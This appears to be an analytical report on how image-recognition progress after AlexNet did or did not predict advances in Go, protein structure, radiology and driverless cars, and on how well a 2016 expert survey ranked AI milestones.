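These conditions help explain why progress was fast once it began, but not when it began. Go had a clear score and didn't require a robot long before 2014, and researchers had been trying convolutional networks on it for twenty years. Maddison and colleagues list attempts from 1994, 1996 and 2008, all with modest success. In the 2008 attempt, Ilya Sutskever, later one of AlexNet's creators, and Vinod Nair predicted 34.6% of expert moves with a small network. That matched the best methods of the time but was far from enough to play well. Researchers still lacked larger networks and the computing power to train them.

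An early attempt to use deep networks in protein research also stalled. In 2012, a group used one without the residual design to predict contact maps, and Wang and colleagues report that adding layers beyond about ten did not improve it.

People remember AlphaGo and AlphaFold partly because they worked, so disappointing attempts to apply image-recognition methods to other fields after AlexNet are especially informative. In drug discovery, for example, several groups from 2015 onward trained convolutional networks on three-dimensional images of a protein with a small molecule in its pocket, to predict whether the molecule would bind. The task seemed to meet the same conditions as Go and protein structure, because it had a standard benchmark with over a million examples and predictions could be scored without lab experiments.

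The early results looked excellent, but in 2019 researchers found that a network did about as well on the benchmark when they removed the protein from the image. It had learned to tell the binding molecules from the benchmark's decoys by differences that had little to do with binding. Networks trained on measured structures of proteins with bound molecules avoided that problem, but there were far fewer of those structures, and on the same benchmark the networks did no better than an ordinary docking program from 2010.

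## From image recognition to radiology

Radiology looked like an easier target for image recognition than Go or protein structure, because a scan is already an image. In October 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Networks matched doctors on several narrow tests in that time, but ten years after the prediction, American hospitals are short of radiologists.

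### Hinton's forecast

Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. He added that it might take ten, and he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he was speaking at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were also on stage and that neither objected. Hinton told the New Yorker much the same thing (Mukherjee 2017, *AI versus MD*).

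The argument started from the premise that image-recognition methods could be applied directly to radiology. Hospitals hold millions of scans with written reports, so researchers could fine-tune an ImageNet network to name diseases instead of objects. Hinton expected such a network to outperform radiologists because it would get far more experience than any of them.

Hinton's advice about training also assumed that reading scans was nearly the whole job. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so someone who started in 2016 would have qualified just as the forecast was due to come true. Gans separates the prediction about diagnosis, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice, which depended on many things outside it.

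Other experts disagreed about what would follow. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, thought a specialised radiologist might be in more danger from machines than the radiologist's own assistant, according to Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*. In a lecture that November, Keith Dreyer, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, predicted that AI would augment the profession, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016).

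Radiology's own history supported Dreyer's view. In the 1990s clinics quickly adopted software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). The software was slow and awkward to use, and Scientific American's *Rise of Robot Radiologists* mentions studies in which clinics with it made more errors than clinics without it. Someone using that episode as a baseline would have forecast fast adoption and little replacement of radiologists, which is closer to what happened.

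### Early results

In December 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google published results for a network that detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. They fine-tuned Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, using about 128,000 photographs of the back of the eye, each graded by at least three eye doctors. They then tested it against the majority opinion of at least seven ophthalmologists. On the larger of two test sets, with 9,963 images, the network detected 90.3% of the cases that needed referral (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 98.1% of the others (its specificity). It did about as well as the individual ophthalmologists.

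Mike Voets and colleagues in Norway tried and failed to reproduce this in 2019 with public images. They measured the AUC, the chance that a network rates a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. Google's network had scored 0.99 on both test sets, while theirs scored 0.95 on one and 0.85 on the other. They had only one grade per training image, so poorer labels may explain much of the gap. In Google's own trial in Thai clinics, its system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, and nurses had often taken them in badly lit rooms.

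CheXNet, which a Stanford group including Ng released in November 2017, was closer to a radiologist's work. The group fine-tuned another ImageNet network on a public collection of about 112,000 chest X-rays, then compared it with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 X-rays. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were correct. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though one scored 0.442. All the scores are low because the radiologists often disagreed about which X-rays showed pneumonia, and there was no independent test to settle it.

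The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner criticised the collection, whose labels software had extracted from written reports. When he looked at the images, he found many labels wrong. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also showed the tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a network could score well by finding the tube. The radiologists in the comparison also lacked the patient's history and earlier X-rays, which they would normally consult.

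Mammography produced a similar result on a larger scale. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine test sets. But it cites a review in which AI did only about as well as radiologists on consecutive women from real screening programmes. Test sets usually contain many more cancers than ordinary screening does, so better performance on them may not carry over to screening.

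### Radiology in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,039 AI devices for radiology, nearly 80% of all the AI devices it had authorised, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 AI devices in total in the September 2026 list and puts radiology's share at 76%, or about 1,230. Most makers use the 510(k) procedure, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but usually not that patients do better.

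Some hospitals use these tools heavily. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota runs more than 250 AI models across its departments. One measures kidney volume and saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. The imaging company SimonMed used AI to move X-rays with likely fractures to the front of the queue, and says the average time to report them fell from about two days to under eight hours between 2022 and 2025 (SimonMed, 2026). But reports on X-rays without fractures also got faster. Reordering a queue can't speed up every report in it, so something else must have improved as well.

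The number of radiologists has kept growing. Mayo's radiology staff had risen by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who found that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business.

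### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI helps patients comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every Swedish mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains.

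Using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. If standard practice takes two readings per woman, the AI group needed about 1.1. The reduction could not have exceeded 50%, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial therefore tested replacing most of the second readings, and it can't show what would happen without the first reading.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the full results. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference too large to put down to chance. The trial also counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result showed that having fewer mammograms read twice hadn't led to noticeably more missed cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

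The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The raw counts in ecancer are consistent with some overdiagnosis. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, a real benefit is more likely because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. Longer follow-up could settle the question.

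### Four dates

Hinton's forecast treated four events as one: AI matching doctors on a test set, gaining regulatory clearance, proving its benefit in a trial and replacing labour. Transpara has reached the first three, and each can be dated.

| Event in mammography | Date | Years after AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA clears Transpara | November 2018 | 6.1 |
| Transpara matches radiologists on test sets | March 2019 | 6.4 |
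| MASAI shows that screening with AI finds more cancers | February 2025 | 12.3 |
| MASAI reports on interval cancers | January 2026 | 13.3 |
| AI replaces radiologists | Not by October 2026 | At least 14 |

Progress on ImageNet was most useful for predicting when medical test-set results would appear. Gulshan's group published a year after the network it adapted, and for CheXNet the gap was about 15 months. Protein researchers had needed nine months to adapt a vision network. Someone who expected medical researchers to adapt a good vision network in about a year, given enough labelled images, would have been right both times.

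Transpara received clearance slightly before the comparison with 101 radiologists was published. Clearance depended mainly on the regulator's requirements, which could not be inferred from ImageNet's record. In April 2018 the FDA had also authorised a system that diagnoses retinopathy without a specialist. Sánchez reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in its main trial of 900 people. Software therefore took over a complete diagnostic decision within five years of Hinton's remarks, but it was a single yes-or-no question that eye doctors, not radiologists, usually answer.

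MASAI's organisers had to recruit 106,000 women and then follow them for two years to count interval cancers, so the wait for the trial results had little to do with computer vision. A forecaster who knew how screening trials work could have estimated that delay fairly well without knowing anything about neural networks.

Better image recognition may now be adding little in mammography. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a system on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. Other systems reached almost the same overall accuracy, and the study suggests that standalone AI may be near its performance limit.

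### What held radiology back

ImageNet drew its training and test pictures from the same collection, so its scores did not measure how well a network would handle pictures from elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. They also found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one hospital and about 1% of those from the other, so recognising the hospital would help a network predict the diagnosis.

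Retraining on local scans helps. SimonMed fine-tuned a model on more than 150,000 of its own examinations, which raised the model's sensitivity to lung nodules from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity. But a retrained model may need new approval from the regulator, which can cause further delay.

Rare findings are harder still. ImageNet supplied about a thousand pictures for each category, while CheXNet's 112,000 X-rays included only 227 labelled as hernias. False alarms also far outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. If a condition appears in one scan in 1,000, a model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity will find 9 of the 10 real cases in 10,000 scans and raise about 200 false alarms.

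Most cleared models look for only one condition, so covering a radiologist's work takes dozens of them. If a radiologist ran 50 models with 98% specificity and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm on a healthy scan would be

$$1 - 0.98^{50} = 64\%.$$

Detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check each alarm it raises, according to Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

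Liability discourages hospitals from using automated diagnosis without a radiologist. Insurers hesitate to cover it because a faulty model could harm many patients before anyone noticed, whereas a radiologist's mistake usually harms one. Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove the risk, though. Sánchez cites experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

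Radiologists' other tasks would limit replacement even if the software were perfect. According to Mousa, radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. They spend the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the diagnosis, a hospital could manage the same workload with a third fewer radiologists, but if the remaining work rose by 50%, it would need the original number again.

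### Whether only the employment forecast was wrong

Hinton has revised his claim twice. In 2025 he told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He gave a fuller account in June 2026 in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. He also hadn't allowed for hospitals ordering more scans as reading them got cheaper. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he no longer gives a date.

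Cheaper reading is unlikely to explain much of radiologists' employment record by itself. Suppose reading makes up 30% of a scan's cost and AI halves the time it takes. The scan would become 15% cheaper, but hospitals would have to order twice as many to keep radiologists as busy reading as before. Demand rarely responds that strongly to price. More likely, AI has not yet saved most radiologists much time, and demand for scans was growing anyway.

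Hinton seems to have been wrong about capability as well as employment, although his defenders usually concede only the employment error. His capability forecast was right if "do better than radiologists" means matching them on selected findings in a test set, which networks did by 2019. It was wrong if the phrase means reading the ordinary mix of scans in a hospital, which no system could do by October 2021. The second reading seems closer to what he meant, because being good at a few findings would not have been a reason to stop training radiologists. If "completely obvious" stands for 95%, his Brier score is 0.0025 on the first reading and 0.90 on the second.

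The ten-year version of the forecast, due in October 2026, comes closer to being right. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes models that examine a whole scan, compare it with earlier ones and draft a report. On about 238,000 past examinations, the models found many abnormalities that the original radiologists had missed, and expert panels confirmed them. But the company ran this study itself, the models were still investigational, and a radiologist signs each report. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared one of the first chest X-ray programs built on a foundation model, a large pretrained network that developers can adapt to many tasks. Report-writing models also rely on advances in language processing that came after Hinton's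 forecast, so even the capability he predicted depended partly on a field other than image recognition.

Gans thinks that because radiologists seemed unusually exposed to AI, their survival should make people more confident that AI won't displace other workers. That inference depends on how closely other jobs resemble radiology. Licensing, liability and time spent with other doctors all protected radiologists, and many jobs have none of these protections. Hinton gives call centres as a counterexample. He expects AI to replace their staff because cheaper answers won't make customers call much more often.

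## From image recognition to self-driving cars

Driverless cars were already on public roads when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in October 2012. Better image recognition helped them detect objects, but the first driverless taxi service didn't open to the public until eight years later. Five well-known forecasts made between 2012 and 2017 were all at least three years too early, although most were based on progress in driving itself, not in vision.

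### Forecasts from 2012 to 2017

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. DARPA, the American military's research agency, later ran three contests for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant covered just over seven miles of a 142-mile desert route. Five vehicles finished a similar route in 2005, and in 2007 six finished a course through a mock town with other traffic. The leading cars located obstacles mainly with laser scanners and did not use deep learning. Google hired several engineers from the winning teams and began its own project in 2009.

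On 25 September 2012, at the signing of California's driverless car law, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that one could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). Google's cars had by then driven themselves more than 300,000 miles (Chea, *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, 2012). They used cameras, radar, lasers and a database collected by manually driven cars (Claims Journal, *California Governor Gives Green Light to Driverless Cars*, 2012). Brin spoke before AlexNet's win, so his forecast can't have depended on it.

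The table compares Brin's forecast with four later ones. The third column is a judgment based on what each company was building at the time.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main basis | Error by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People can ride in driverless cars within five years | Google's driving project | 3 years too early |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Google's driving project | About 6 years too early |
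| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Mostly vision | At least 9 years too early |
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of driverless cars in ride services in 2021 | A decade of its own driving research, plus vision and laser firms it had invested in | Almost 5 years too early so far |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | A partnership with General Motors | Over 5 years too early so far |

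On a strict reading, Brin's prediction came true late, in October 2020, when Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public. He was right if rides for selected residents with a safety driver at the wheel count, because Waymo began offering those in Phoenix in April 2017.

Urmson was stating a goal more than a forecast. This report measures his error up to the summer of 2025, when Waymo first let teenagers in Phoenix ride alone. By December 2026 teenagers could ride alone in eight areas, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), but none of them was in California, where Urmson's team worked.

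The other three errors are minimums. Ford closed its driverless car venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Cars that can drive without human input in all conditions still don't exist, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Musk's forecast depended most on vision and had the largest error. Tesla used cameras and radar but not the laser scanners that most of its rivals considered essential. However, this one case is weak evidence that reasoning from vision was the mistake, because forecasters who relied on driving's own record were also far too optimistic. That record looked encouraging, since driverless cars had gone from seven miles in 2004 to 300,000 in 2012. But nearly all of those miles were driven with a person ready to take over, so they didn't show how far the cars could go without help.

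### What image recognition supplied

The software in a driverless car usually works in stages. Perception finds the objects around the car and labels them. Prediction estimates where each one will go, planning chooses a path, and a control program turns that path into steering and braking. Advances in image recognition mainly improved perception.

A label such as "pedestrian" does not indicate whether the person is about to step off the kerb. A parked car and one about to pull out can look the same in a photograph. Prediction is harder than labelling partly because other people react to what the car does. If the car edges forward at a junction, another driver may give way or speed up, so the planning software has to account for several possible outcomes.

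Brooks describes an incident on his steep street in San Francisco. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past its side, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while Brooks stood in its way. He thinks any human driver would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned round. The Waymo eventually turned round, probably after a remote worker told it where to go.

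Rare events can also overwhelm a whole fleet. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that this is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that cars waited in the road and blocked junctions. The cars had detected that the lights were out, so better image recognition would not have solved the problem.

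### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

The traffic-sign contest of 2011 is a good example of the difference between accuracy on a benchmark and reliability on the road. The winning program identified 99.46% of the pictures correctly, according to Markoff, while 32 human participants averaged 98.84%. Suppose a car with this program passes ten signs per mile, an invented figure, and reads each sign once. It will make

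$$10 \times 0.0054 = 0.054 \text{ errors per mile},$$

or one every 19 miles. Human drivers have 4.06 crashes per million miles that are serious enough to report to the police, according to Collision Repair Mag's summary of the IIHS research. That is one every 246,000 miles. If every misread sign caused a crash, the car would crash about 13,000 times as often as a person.

Most misread signs are harmless. The human participants made twice as many errors as the program, yet people don't crash every nine miles. They look again, slow down when unsure, and rely on other drivers to avoid them, none of which the benchmark measures.

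A car can look again too. If it reads each sign five times and takes the majority answer, and if the errors are independent, the chance of getting a sign wrong falls to about

$$10 \times 0.0054^3 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6},$$

or one error every 64,000 miles. But snow or a sticker can make the program misread the same sign every time. If only 1% of its errors are of this kind, the car will still misread a sign about every 1,900 miles. Fixing all of them would raise the benchmark score by about 0.005 percentage points, so the improvement that matters most on the road would hardly appear in the results.

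Proving that a car is safe takes a very long time even when it is. If serious crashes happen at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that a car is safer than a human driver, a company that has had no serious crashes needs this chance to be 5% at the human rate, so

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

Human drivers have 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, according to Waymo's safety page. To show that its cars are safer, Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, almost 50 times as far as Google's cars had driven when Brin made his forecast. Deaths are rarer, at a little more than one per 100 million miles in the United States, so Waymo would need roughly 250 million miles without one. It might have to start the count again after a large change to the software.

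In 2012, a forecaster who knew the human crash rate could have calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The result would have been a good reason to doubt predictions that the cars would arrive within a few years. The forecaster could not have used the ImageNet results to estimate how long driving those miles would take.

### The record in late 2026

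In October 2015 a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone in one of Google's cars on public roads in Austin. This demonstration came three years after AlexNet's win, but Waymo's public service in Phoenix didn't start for another five years. Waymo then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to IIHS.

Growth has been much faster since. Infobae reports that Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and from two or three markets to 15. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Bloomberg estimates that more than half of the fleet is in San Francisco and Los Angeles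 (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

Other American operators are far behind. General Motors suspended its Cruise service in late 2023, after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and shut the service down a year later. Amazon's Zoox runs a small service in Las Vegas and San Francisco. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's robotaxis still had a person on board or in a car following them. In China, Baidu said its Apollo Go service had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

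Waymo is the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the others. IIHS researchers examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

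Waymo's own figure for crashes with injuries is similar. The company reports 82% fewer over 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, and IIHS found 81% fewer over a shorter period. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. An earlier peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

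These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the roads they use. But the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and Quartz (2026) points out that the cars in the data drove only on city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways. The company stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and resumed at the end of July.

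The cars still need help from people. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that they made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September 2026, or about one every 200 miles. That is much less often than "every few miles", which Brooks had reported was the general belief. Nearly half of the cars' miles in the state were driven without a passenger, and the cars needed help on those miles too, so remote workers add to the cost of each paid ride.

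### Brooks's time scales and predictions

Brooks argues that people get dates wrong because they confuse four processes that move at different speeds:

- A new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Publicity can spread within months.
- Deployment on a large scale typically takes twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale deployment.

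By this account, AlexNet could transform the methods of vision research in two years without helping much to predict when cars would drive themselves, because self-driving requires deployment.

Brooks also keeps a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he says none of those has come true. The list isn't a random sample, and many of the executives were competing for investors and customers, which gave them good reason to name early dates. They had also heard one another's forecasts, so the eighteen failures are weaker evidence than eighteen independent failures would be.

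On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions of his own, most of them in the form "no earlier than". The table shows four of his predictions about driverless taxis in American cities:

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A service in a major city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022 |
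| Services in 10 major cities, in cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, but with cars that it uses only as taxis |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo had 15 markets in December 2026 |
| A service in a major city with any pick-up and drop-off point | 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

He was much closer to the truth than the executives were. But a "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right, because it counts as correct even if the event happens much later or never.

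Brooks also scores himself rather generously. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like what he predicted for 2032 at the earliest, but he doesn't count it because remote workers help the cars and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. In mid-2026 he agreed to accept remote help for the 50-city prediction, where it made no difference to his score. If he accepted it for the 2032 prediction too, his only remaining objection would be the drop-off points. IIHS classifies Waymo's cars as Level 4, meaning they can do all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions.

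A reader suggested to Brooks that technologies now spread faster than cars once did. Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. Waymo's tenfold growth in about two years supports the reader's suggestion, but it began from a very low starting point. Brooks's figures imply that the United States has about 260 million cars. Waymo's 4,000 are about 0.0015% of that total, and even 20,000 would be less than 0.01%.

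### Progress from larger models

Others think self-driving cars progressed slowly mainly because engineers wrote too much of the software by hand, and that progress sped up once companies trained large models on driving data. The best published evidence for this comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human drivers.

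The models are transformers, but instead of the next word they predict the next small movement of up to eight road users. They receive five seconds of history and predict the following eleven. The average prediction error, or loss, fell with the amount of computing $C$ used in training, roughly as

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty,$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computing can't lower. To use ten times as much computing efficiently, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data.

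Better predictions don't necessarily improve driving, because a small error can put the car in a position that wasn't in the training data. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore let the models drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car crashed or if it travelled much more or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute increased. Earlier researchers often found that better predictions did not improve driving, but they compared models of different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale.

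Waymo's perception system gave the study's models the position, speed and size of each road user, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, but no images. All of the improvement therefore came from prediction and planning, the two stages that image recognition had helped least. The method came from language processing, so by 2025 a forecaster might have learned more about progress in self-driving from language models than from image recognition.

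Baniodeh and colleagues warn that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a law for driving performance. They also saw signs that the loss was approaching its floor, perhaps because they had too little data or because the perception system passed on too little detail. If the perception system is the cause, better vision could become important again. Observing other vehicles may make data easier to get, since ten miles of it improved the models about as much as two or three miles of a Waymo employee's driving. But Waymo's own cars made all the observations, so cheaper recordings from other sources might be less useful.

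Large models can't explain when driverless taxis first arrived, because Waymo opened its service in 2020 and its researchers published the designs that Baniodeh and colleagues used only in 2022 and 2023. Such models may have contributed to the growth since 2024, but Waymo also bought more cars, raised billions of dollars and won permission to operate in more places. To predict a date from the scaling curve, a forecaster would still need to know how much computing Waymo will buy, how failures in simulation relate to crashes on the road, and when regulators will be satisfied.

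## What researchers expected to come first

Most of the forecasts about radiology and driverless cars came from a few prominent people, each speaking about one field. Surveys are a better test of claims about the order of progress, because many researchers answer questions about many fields at the same time. Researchers have ranked milestones somewhat better than chance, but they expected progress too early in robotics and far too late in mathematics.

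### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, AI Impacts and academics at Oxford and Yale surveyed everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied. Respondents estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to. Between 24 and 52 people answered for each milestone.

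Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median forecast is the time at which the average curve reaches 50%.

The table shows nine milestones from different fields. The expected dates count from the end of May 2016.

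| Milestone | Median forecast (years) | Expected date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | January 2020 | Met July 2019 (Pluribus) |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 5.6 | January 2022 | Apparently not met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6.0 | May 2022 | Near miss in October 2019 (AlphaStar) |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 7.8 | March 2024 | Met by February 2023, probably in September 2022 (Whisper) |
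| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | August 2024 | Met by February 2023, probably in August 2021 (Codex) |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | October 2024 | Apparently not met |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | March 2025 | Met March 2020 (Agent57) |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | January 2026 | Probably met March 2023 (GPT-4) |
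| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | March 2050 | Met November 2025 (DeepSeekMath-V2) |

"Met" means that someone has published a result that fits the description. This is stricter than "feasible", since a laboratory may be able to do something that it never tries. The verdicts come from several places:

- For poker, Atari and StarCraft, the table follows Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*. AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of players on the European server but did not beat the very best.
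- For speech and Python, it follows Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, who decided that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met by February 2023. The more exact dates are the release dates of the models most likely to have met them.
- Levermore marked the essay as unmet because GPT-4 was not yet public. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that he thought GPT-4 met the criteria.
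- DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student scored 90. The exact date is open to dispute because this is the company's own account. But *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, so the skill itself is hard to doubt.
- Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations, but none seems to have matched a store employee on both quality and speed.

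Some verdicts are disputed. Levermore marked the Atari milestone as unmet in 2023, three years after the result that Zhang and colleagues accept.

### How many pairs came in the right order

Nine milestones make 36 pairs. Three of these can't be ranked yet because neither milestone has been met. Respondents predicted the order correctly for 17 of the other 33, about what chance would give. Laundry and StarCraft account for 10 of the 16 mistakes, because respondents expected both to come before almost everything else.

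This count depends heavily on how strictly one judges the StarCraft milestone. If AlphaStar's near miss counts as meeting it in 2019, 23 of 35 pairs came in the right order.

Comparing all 32 milestones is fairer because it avoids choosing which to include. Levermore lists the median forecasts from the version of the question that gave probabilities and asked for years. Pairing each of the 10 milestones he counts as met with each of the 22 he counts as unmet gives 220 pairs. The medians are equal in 58 pairs, and in 105 of the other 162, or 65%, respondents correctly expected the met milestone first. Milestones reached since February 2023 don't change this count, because they still came after the first ten.

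So the ranking was only somewhat informative. Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than respondents expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Respondents expected AI to fold laundry four years before it could write a good school essay. The mistake was understandable in 2016, when image recognition had just reached human scores, language models still wrote poorly, and robots seemed mainly to need better vision.

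Levermore also tested the ranking with the Brier score, where lower is better. The forecasts scored 0.21, or 0.19 in another version of his post. When he shuffled the dates at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest.

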